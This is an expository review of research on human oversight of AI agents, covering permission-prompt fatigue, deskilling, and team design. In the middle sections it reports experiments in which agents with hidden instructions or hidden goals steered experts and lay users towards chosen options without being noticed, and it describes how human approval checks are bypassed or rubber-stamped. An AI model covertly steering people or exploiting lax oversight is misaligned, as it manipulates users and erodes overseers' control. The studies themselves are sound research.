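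Anthropic also had an interest in the result. A low score for human reviewers supported its decision to withdraw the prompts as a default. It sells the agent, which runs for longer without them, and it published the experiment in a product announcement that advertised higher output. The result is still hard to dismiss on these grounds because the effect is so large. Even if careful programmers blocked four times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve nearly half. But a precise estimate needs a study by someone without a commercial interest in the result.

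The company's usage records show that many people went further than careless clicking and stopped the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written their own rules for what the agent could do without asking, and most of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule might let the agent run any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

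Some of these users must have decided, reasonably, that the prompts weren't worth their time. Others may not have realized how much they had allowed. Either way, they had made one decision in place of hundreds, before seeing any of the commands it would cover.

People who still review an agent's work also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These checks are often good, but they miss an agent that departs from its plan or a mistake that the tests don't cover. Careless approvals can also have effects after the session ends, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training could reinforce poor oversight.

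### Following the agent when neither option is wrong

Unlike a planted command, much professional work has no correct response, and people often assume that the human contribution is safest there. In *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic describes the usual division of labour, in which the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The company's researchers tested whether experts actually make those decisions.

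Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with working out what caused what. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code. The cooperative ran an advisory programme for its farms, and the analyst had to estimate the programme's effect and recommend either expanding it to every farm or ending it. The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out along with the options for each:

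| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in level between farms | Comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms to assess | All the cooperative's members | Only the farms enrolled in the programme |
| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
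| Recommendation | Expand the programme | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. None of the participants knew or guessed that the agent had an assigned leaning.

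On the first four decisions, the participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Had they ignored the agent, the coin flips would have produced agreement about half the time. The researchers' main measure was the difference between groups. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose a given option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. (The two figures are equivalent: if 86% choose an option when the agent is for it and 14% when the agent is against it, the difference is 72 points.)

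The agent also influenced participants who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But when they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. A manager would have learned little by asking these analysts how much they had relied on the agent.

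#### A weaker effect on the recommendation

The agent's leaning on the fifth decision, the recommendation itself, had a much smaller effect. It moved the choice by 17 points, roughly equivalent to following the agent 58% of the time. This result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069, so a difference this large would appear about 7% of the time if the leaning had no effect). It is weak evidence that the leaning influenced participants, but it doesn't show a lack of influence, because a trial with 50 participants making one recommendation each could easily have missed a moderate effect.

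By this stage the analysts could also check the agent's advice against their own estimates. The cooperative's board wanted the programme to raise productivity by about 3 to 4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. An analyst whose estimate was 1% therefore had an obvious reason to resist an agent that argued for expansion. The researchers tested whether the agent could persuade people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, and found a 23-point effect that was again not significant.

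But the estimate depended on the earlier decisions. Measuring yield per hectare instead of yield per unit of cost, or assessing only the enrolled farms, could move the result across the board's threshold. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's assigned leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So an analyst could reject the agent's advice about the programme and still reach a conclusion that the coin flips had largely determined.

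The unplanned analysis deserves less weight than the 86%. The researchers publicly registered their plan for the main comparisons, which is meant to stop people from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. But they registered it only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. The late registration hardly matters for the gap between 86% and 50%, which is too large to come from choosing a favorable analysis. It would matter more for a borderline result such as the one on the recommendation.

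#### Why this is different from missing an error

Researchers who study overreliance usually ask whether people accept a machine's advice when it is wrong and reject it when it is right. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this question has no answer here. A participant who followed the agent and chose yield per hectare made no mistake. A reviewer who searched the finished analysis for errors would find none, and planting known errors would not reveal this kind of deference.

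Following the agent may even have been sensible. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the two groups were comparable, an analyst who let the agent lead usually produced better work in less time.

The client lost an independent judgment. An analyst's signature normally implies that a second person has considered the alternatives, but there is little evidence of that in most of these decisions. In 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked what the alternatives were. This matters more when many people use the same agent. When it wasn't assigned a leaning, the agent chose the same set of five options in 91% of test runs. If a hundred cooperatives each hired a different analyst and all the analysts used this agent,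 their agreement would look like a consensus but might reflect one model's tendencies. IT之家 reports that the researchers are also concerned about safety reviews of AI, which are supposed to be independent of the systems they examine.

The agent did not need to deceive participants to influence them. It argued for one side and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 77% of the decisions, it made its argument before the participant had expressed a view. The likely mechanism is anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people meet pulls their later judgments towards it. Anchoring also happens without AI, and people are poor at noticing it in themselves. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. Estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience were influenced as heavily as students.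 The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgment.

Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts found the agent's arguments convincing or just went along with them. An analyst who weighs a good argument and accepts it has exercised judgment, and the 60% who changed sides when the agent disagreed could include many who did so. It is harder to argue that the analysts who never took a position exercised judgment.

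The result also may not extend to other settings. The agent was instructed to take a side, which ordinary agents aren't, although the 91% suggests that they have leanings of their own. The study used only one task, with invented data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure a farm's productivity. Anthropic also paid for the study, though the findings are unfavorable to its agent.

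Deference can also lead people towards options that are plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and 14 colleagues, published in September 2026. In it, 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three inferior ones. Some advisors were neutral, while others had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. Those with a hidden goal shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87% of people still called these advisors helpful. The participants were not professionals at work, but the result shows that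 people can feel well advised while being steered towards a worse option.

### Who keeps checking?

Complacency is not universal. In the flight simulation, it did not appear when people had only one task, and it was much weaker when the automation's reliability kept changing. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about what they want, though some users may reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found a fault.

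Studies disagree about whether experts check automation more carefully. In the trial with the farming cooperative, none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion 16 years earlier. But in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent to complete a data-science assessment that a large US company uses in hiring. Participants with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's output.

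The two results are compatible. Ma and colleagues studied work that could be invalid, so experts could use their knowledge to find faults. There were no faults to find in the cooperative's data, and knowing the methods well only made it easier to see that the agent's option was respectable. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts tend to rely on AI too much when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The analysts who knew statistics but not farming were in a similar position.

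The sample was small, at twenty people, and the method may have made the experts look more careful than they usually are. Ma and colleagues asked participants to think aloud as they worked, and explaining their work to an observer may encourage people to do checks they would skip in a normal office.

Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the assessment, but they were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts who broke the task down and examined the agent's work completed less. An employer who judged candidates by how much they finished would have preferred those who checked less.

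## Does supervising a machine wear away the skill that supervision needs?

People mostly learn to judge a kind of work by doing it. If the agent takes over all the invoice matching, a clerk who did it by hand for ten years may slowly forget how, and a new clerk may never learn. Either way, the company loses fallback skill, a person's ability to do or judge the work when the machine fails.

### Bainbridge's ironies

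The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants with some examples from the cockpit. It describes designers who consider operators unreliable and therefore automate as much of the job as they can. They can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when something unusual happens. Taking over is the hardest part of the old job, and it is rarely needed. The machine now does the easy work that used to give operators practice.

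An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only been monitoring may become a novice again. When they take over, they can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over only when something has gone wrong.

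Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching helps little if trainees never apply it. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

Another irony would remain even if operators lost none of their skill. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to confirm that the decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The person can't redo the calculation in time and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which results to accept.

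The paper is an argument supported by scattered findings. It doesn't measure how quickly skills fade, or which ones.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Supervisors can struggle to take over even when their skills are intact, because they don't know enough about what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks this picture when the alarm sounds, and must either act on very little information or spend time catching up. Researchers call this tendency to take over slowly and badly after a period of monitoring the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris's volunteers had this problem when their expert system failed, although they were unlikely to have forgotten how to navigate during the experiment.

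A programmer with 20 years' experience whose agent has spent the afternoon rewriting a program needs time and a good account of what changed, not retraining. Bainbridge thought a person could take over if the process could safely wait several minutes. If a failure unfolds in seconds, the machine has to respond by itself, and if it can't do so reliably and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Automation can also shorten the time available by compensating for a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. An AI agent that works around one error after another could have the same effect.

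### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

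Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or something else at the centres may have changed. Sánchez considers the result an early signal that doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori similarly called their work hypothesis-generating in their reply to a letter about it from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

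The reply also cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Flying by hand depends on the fine timing that Bainbridge expected to deteriorate, so the study is weaker evidence about whether a clerk or programmer will forget how to judge an agent's work.

A Norwegian trial then tested what happens when the software goes away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. (Mori worked on both studies.) They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

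| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the later period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once the software is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but got used to waiting for the marks, which would be closer to complacency. An earlier eye-tracking study, which both teams cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI. This would not help a patient examined without the software, but the doctor would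 need to change a habit rather than retrain.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out skill loss, though. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors took part for about two years on average, and ordinary improvement over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Skill loss among experts is still plausible, but these studies don't establish that it lasts.

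### Do beginners learn less?

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet learned a skill, because researchers can randomize who gets the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once. The 52 participants, mostly junior engineers, completed two coding tasks with or without an AI assistant and then took a quiz.

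Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, while the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). It was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs to catch an agent's mistakes. The AI group was only about two minutes faster (23 minutes compared with 25), which was not a significant difference.

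How people used the assistant seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked questions may have been more curious or able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so we can't tell whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

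The evidence over longer periods is only correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who had qualified for elite contests. Perhaps the qualifiers used AI to support their practice, while the others used it to avoid practising.

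AI can also help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better, though the study covered only six doctors and relied on existing records. The kind of help may explain the difference. Detection software gives trainees immediate feedback on their own search by marking growths they overlooked, whereas a coding assistant can provide the finished answer before the learner has tried anything.

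*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but they are small. AI companies have usage records covering enormous numbers of people, but these show what people produce rather than what they learn.

### How much practice would keep a skill steady?

One answer comes from a simple model that Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) devised in *Managing the Human Fallback* to study how firms divide work between people and AI. Bauer (2026) applied the model to several professions in *The Institutional Window*.

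Suppose people work a share *h* of cases themselves and leave the rest to the AI, which fails in a share *π* of all cases. Working on failures builds skill at rate *φ*, and leaving cases to the AI erodes it at rate *γ*. The change in skill is then proportional to

φπh − γ(1 − h).

The first term is learning, which happens only when a person is working on a case and the AI fails at it. The second is forgetting. Skill holds steady when the terms are equal, which gives

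h = γ/(φπ + γ).

With *γ* = 0.02 and *φ* = 0.5, staff can stay able to replace the AI only if they work 17% of cases themselves when it fails one time in five, 67% when it fails one time in 50, and 95% when it fails one time in 500, which would leave the AI almost unused. The share rises because a better AI gives staff fewer failures to learn from, while they continue to forget.

These inputs are illustrative, and no one has measured them in a real workplace. Bauer's own inputs give 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, but Bauer describes them as reliable only in sign and order of magnitude. (Singh and colleagues also assume that people at least as good as the AI keep their skill regardless, so the formula doesn't apply to experts who are still ahead of it.)

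The dramatic rise to 95% depends on the assumption that only failures teach. Bauer tests this by supposing that actively checking a correct output teaches a fraction *κ* as much as working on a failure. The formula becomes h = γ/(φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ), and with the same illustrative inputs it gives:

| AI's failure rate | Correct outputs teach nothing (κ = 0) | A tenth as much as failures (κ = 0.1) | As much as failures (κ = 1) |
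|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 13% | 4% |
| 2% | 67% | 25% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 95% | 28% | 4% |

Bauer is right that the required share rises with reliability for any *κ* below 1, but it levels off below 30% if people learn even a tenth as much from correct outputs as from failures.

Bauer thinks *κ* is probably close to zero, citing an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The experiment measured how a wrong suggestion affects judgement, not what people learn from checking a correct one.

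Doing cases from scratch may also raise *κ*, because people get the practice whether or not the AI would have succeeded. The Decoder reports that in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers without AI ran into more errors, which apparently helped them understand the library. These were their own errors, not an AI's. Routine cases may still teach little about strange ones, so a company that wants to preserve fallback skill should probably give people a mixture that includes the hardest cases. The formula explains why rare failures can deprive people of practice, but it doesn't show how much practice a hospital or a software company should schedule.

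### A profession with fewer beginners

A company can keep every current employee's skill steady and still run out of skilled people if it stops hiring beginners. Bauer cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and about 20% among young software developers. Bauer attributes this to AI now doing the tasks on which juniors used to learn. The employment figures alone can't show whether that is the cause, or whether the beginners who find jobs learn less.

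The damage from hiring fewer beginners would take years to appear. Suppose it takes ten years to become a senior reviewer, and a profession cuts its intake from 100 beginners a year to 60. The number of new senior reviewers each year would stay the same for ten years, then fall by 40%. If the profession restored its old intake at that point, the number wouldn't recover for another ten years.

Employers have limited reason to prevent this. Singh and colleagues cite economist Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay for training that workers can take to a rival, so trainees pay for it by accepting lower wages. A beginner's routine work used to cover part of the cost. If AI does that work more cheaply, the beginner has less to offer in exchange for training.

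Those who are hired may also learn differently. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior developers interviewed said that learning through AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design, which may be a better use of a senior colleague's time. Some set themselves strict rules, such as never using a function they didn't understand. One had been a junior for a year and another for four months, so this discipline didn't seem to depend on experience.

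### Can people practise, or learn something else?

Bainbridge's original paper offered the simplest reply to its own argument, which was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues propose the same for doctors, with scheduled "AI-off" sessions and separate records of how well they perform with and without the software. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require a minimum number of cases without AI before granting access to it, and cite Shell, which asks early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. These proposals are practical, but they don't include measurements of how much practice is enough.

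Scheduled practice on ordinary work won't prepare people for rare failures, but simulators can. Bainbridge thought that even a primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, though training fast reactions requires a realistic and expensive one. Because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't imagined, Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and observed that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

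Another reply is that some skills are no longer worth keeping. Van de Sande and colleagues call the change "skill reallocation" because a doctor who spends less effort scanning each image can focus more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

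This argument is persuasive where people can stop work if the machine breaks, but less so where the machine can fail without anyone noticing. A company whose payments agent crashes can usually pay its suppliers a day late. But if detection software starts to miss a certain kind of growth, the doctor gets no warning to go back to searching unaided.

People also gain new skills. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. About 37% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12% described new kinds of work, such as building and directing agents. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) presents AI-assisted development as a learnable skill that experienced programmers don't always have, so they may need training too.

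But the new skills don't necessarily replace the old ones. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* also links incomplete checking to developers' loss of understanding of their code. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that they broke large problems into parts and stepped through code with a debugger less often when they used AI. Shen and Tamkin's AI group also fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill that someone who directs agents still needs when an agent's program fails.

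### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that overseeing AI wears away the attention, judgement and knowledge that oversight requires. Besides Bainbridge's argument, they cite programmers who feel detached from the code they must review, studies that link AI use to weaker critical thinking, and initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model.

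Most of this evidence is about using AI to do a task rather than overseeing it. Brain activity during essay writing doesn't show whether someone can find an agent's mistake, and the Polish doctors were still doing the examinations themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the lowest scorers had handed the coding to the assistant, while those who asked it about concepts did much better. This suggests that careful supervision might preserve some skill, but the comparison is weak because participants chose how to use the assistant.

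Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent's plan while the agent carries it out. That is a good reason to think oversight is difficult, but it doesn't show that overseeing does lasting harm to the overseer's skill. They don't regard a decline in skill as inevitable either, since they recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

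The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people who let AI do unfamiliar work learn less about it, at least in the short run, and are then less prepared to supervise it. Testing the broader claim, that supervising a machine wears away the skill supervision needs, would require following experienced people for months. A software company could randomly assign some programmers only to approve an agent's work and others to also do one task in five by hand. Six months later, it could compare how many faults each group finds without AI.

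## What changes when person and machine are designed as one system?

Testing programmers without their agent shows what they could do if it disappeared, but they normally work with it, and the company depends on how well the two perform together. Some researchers therefore assess people and machines as a joint cognitive system, a single unit that they judge by how well it keeps control of its work.

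### One unit, judged by its control

In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, a reprint of their 1983 paper), Hollnagel and Woods contrasted their approach with earlier research on people and machines, which had mostly dealt with physical and physiological matters, such as whether an operator can reach a lever or read a dial. They wanted to study thinking, such as how an operator and a computer together notice a fault and plan a response.

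Their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems* treats control as a matter of degree. Under strategic control, the person and machine together look ahead and weigh long-term goals. Under tactical control they follow known procedures, and under opportunistic control they react to whatever is most noticeable. Under scrambled control, their next action is close to random. A 2006 companion volume examines patterns across studies of real workplaces, such as how crews coordinate and cope with surprises.

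The approach judges a design mainly by how the person and machine handle disruptions. On an ordinary day, the clerk and the payments agent have tactical control, and almost any design would look adequate. But when the company buys a competitor, 600 unfamiliar suppliers send invoices in a different format. The clerk and the agent might agree on a new procedure, or they might deal first with whichever supplier complains most.

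### Why a list of strengths is not enough

The older way to divide work between a person and a machine is to give each task to whichever does it better. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgement, and what machines do better, such as calculating and repeating a routine. Engineers later called this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that the comparison made machines the standard. Fitts proposed training, design and automation partly to make people perform as reliably as the equipment.

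Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that refining the list of what people and machines each do better will not help them coordinate. The list depends on the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task while the rest of the job stays the same. In their view, the main effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

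If the payments office followed the list, it would give matching to the agent and judgement to the clerk. But the clerk's judgement comes partly from matching invoices. The list also leaves out the tasks that the agent creates, such as writing its instructions, working out why it held a payment, and explaining the delay to the supplier.

### An autopilot that compensated without warning

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outermost right engine lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. A pilot would normally have corrected this with the rudder, but the autopilot, which didn't control the rudder, kept the wings level by turning the control wheel to the left.

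While the crew worked on the engine, the aircraft lost speed, and the autopilot had to turn the wheel further to get the same effect. No alarm warned the crew that the autopilot was nearing the limit of how far it could turn the wheel. When the captain switched the autopilot off to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet. Everyone survived, though two people had serious injuries.

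The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident mainly on the captain, who had concentrated on the engine and failed to monitor the flight instruments. It also cited overreliance on the autopilot. The captain could have noticed the problem, because the instruments showed the loss of speed and the wheel was visibly turned. But *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how people often blame a failure on unreliable individuals who undermined a system that otherwise worked as designed. Here the autopilot's working as designed was part of the problem, because it held the wings level so well that the aircraft felt normal until the captain took over. A human co-pilot who had to hold the wheel further and further to the left would probably have mentioned it.

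Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, describe the same problem with ice on a wing, and report that it played a part in several aviation incidents. They warn that an alarm set to sound at a fixed threshold near the autopilot's limit will usually go off too early, causing constant false alarms, or too late to help. A good warning would depend on the situation, as the co-pilot's remark would.

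### Ten demands on a machine team member

Klein and colleagues began with how people work together. They argue that members of a team enter a "basic compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue a shared goal and to signal if they have to drop out. A motorist rushing someone to hospital may break the rules of the road, but turns on the hazard lights so that others know to expect it. From such examples they derived ten challenges for designers, which translate to the payments agent roughly as follows:

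| Challenge | What the payments agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| Basic compact | Work towards the shared goal and give notice when it can't do its part |
| Adequate models | Keep track of what the clerk is trying to do and whether they are in difficulty |
| Predictability | Treat similar invoices alike, so that the clerk can plan around it |
| Directability | Change course when the clerk tells it to |
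| Revealing status and intentions | Show what it is doing, why, and what comes next |
| Interpreting signals | Recognize from short replies that the clerk is busy |
| Goal negotiation | Discuss whom to pay first when there isn't enough cash for everyone |
| Collaboration | Treat its plan as provisional and open to the clerk's changes |
| Managing attention | Interrupt the clerk for a suspected fraud, but not for a missing postcode |
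| Controlling costs | Keep coordination from taking more time than it saves |

In 2004 no machine came close to this, and Klein and colleagues foresaw none that could fully enter the compact. Language models have since made some of the challenges easier, because an agent can now discuss priorities in plain language, explain its plan and accept a correction halfway through. But predictability may have become harder, because an AI agent makes a new plan for each task, and Klein and colleagues noted that machines that adapt more are also harder to predict.

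The demands also compete. An agent that reports every step reveals its status but takes up the clerk's attention. Sending a message also doesn't ensure that anyone notices it. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a brigade commander phoned a staff member to check that they had seen a change on the shared display, because the display couldn't show who had noticed it. Designers can use the ten challenges as a checklist of such problems, but not to decide when an agent is sending too many messages.

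### Turning the demands into a specification

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, thought that lists of good teamwork gave engineers too little to build from. They reduced the requirements to three, which apply to the person as well as the machine:

- Observability: each makes the relevant parts of its status and knowledge visible to the other, and can interpret what the other shows.
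- Predictability: each acts regularly enough for the other to rely on it when planning.
- Directability: each can influence what the other does, by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

Too much information can be as harmful as too little, so the designer works out how much is enough by going through the task step by step. For each step, the designer rates how well one party could do it alone and what the other could add. Johnson and colleagues call it hard interdependence when the help is essential, and soft interdependence when the help is optional but makes the work more reliable or efficient. They suspect that soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones.

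Suppose an invoice arrives from a known supplier with new bank details. These ratings are assumptions, which a real office would have to test:

| Step | Can the agent do it alone? | What can the clerk add? | What must the design provide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes, with occasional errors | Reliability | The original invoice beside the agent's reading of it |
| Match it to an order | Yes, with occasional errors | Reliability, because the clerk knows of orders that colleagues made by phone | The agent always stops when nothing matches, and the clerk can supply the missing order |
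| Confirm the bank details | No, because it can't phone the supplier | Essential help | The agent always holds the payment and shows the old and new details, and the clerk's answer releases or cancels it |
| Send the payment | Yes | Nothing | A record of the payment |

The third step needs all three properties. The clerk must be able to see that the details changed, count on the agent to hold every such payment, and decide what happens to it. The agent must also be able to check whether the clerk has phoned, so the clerk needs somewhere to record the call.

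The table also shows that the usual permission prompt comes too late, just before the one step where the clerk has nothing to add. A designer would then reverse the roles in a second table, with the clerk doing the matching and the agent pointing out discrepancies, and compare the two tables.

#### A robot and a hose

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams had to operate a simulated humanoid robot remotely as it walked over rough ground, attached a hose to a tap and drove a car. DARPA limited the flow of data to encourage teams to make their robots autonomous. Johnson's team used more data and accepted a penalty so that its operator could stay involved.

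The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't detect whether it had grasped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. The team then made the script run one step at a time and display the next movement. The operator could now spot a bad grasp, but then had to abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

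Over five attempts at the hose task, the team ran 50 of these scripts, and half needed no intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. The team won the 26-team competition with 52 of 60 possible points, and the runner-up scored 39.

The victory is weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in skill and software, and the people who devised the method were on the winning team. The history of the script is more informative, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the team added observability and then directability, and each addition removed a particular obstacle. But Johnson and colleagues don't report how often the earlier versions failed, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

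The team also divided the work by ability, much as Fitts would have done. Signals took at least half a second to travel, too long for the operator to help much with balance, so the team left balancing to the robot. The operator recognized the hose, which is easy for a person. A list of strengths is therefore a reasonable place to start, provided the designer then works out how the person and the machine will follow and correct each other's actions.

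### When agents outnumber the staff

Anthropic uses its own agents heavily, so its workforce offers an early look at whether automation creates the new work that Dekker and Woods would expect. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The findings come from the internal data of one company, which sells the agents. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the researchers combined employment records, usage logs, calendars and surveys with 17 interviews.

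Wilmers and colleagues found that output rose too, with the company writing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. But people couldn't keep up with what the agents produced. Even for non-technical employees, reading all of it would take half the working week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly reading time, at 250 words a minute, as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 hours in finance and accounting, and 424 hours in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

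The engineers' figure means they can't rely on reading everything as a form of oversight. Nobody needs to, just as a manager doesn't read every email a colleague sends. But the engineers then have to rely on summaries, tests and other agents to decide what deserves attention, and each of these is more automation that somebody has to understand.

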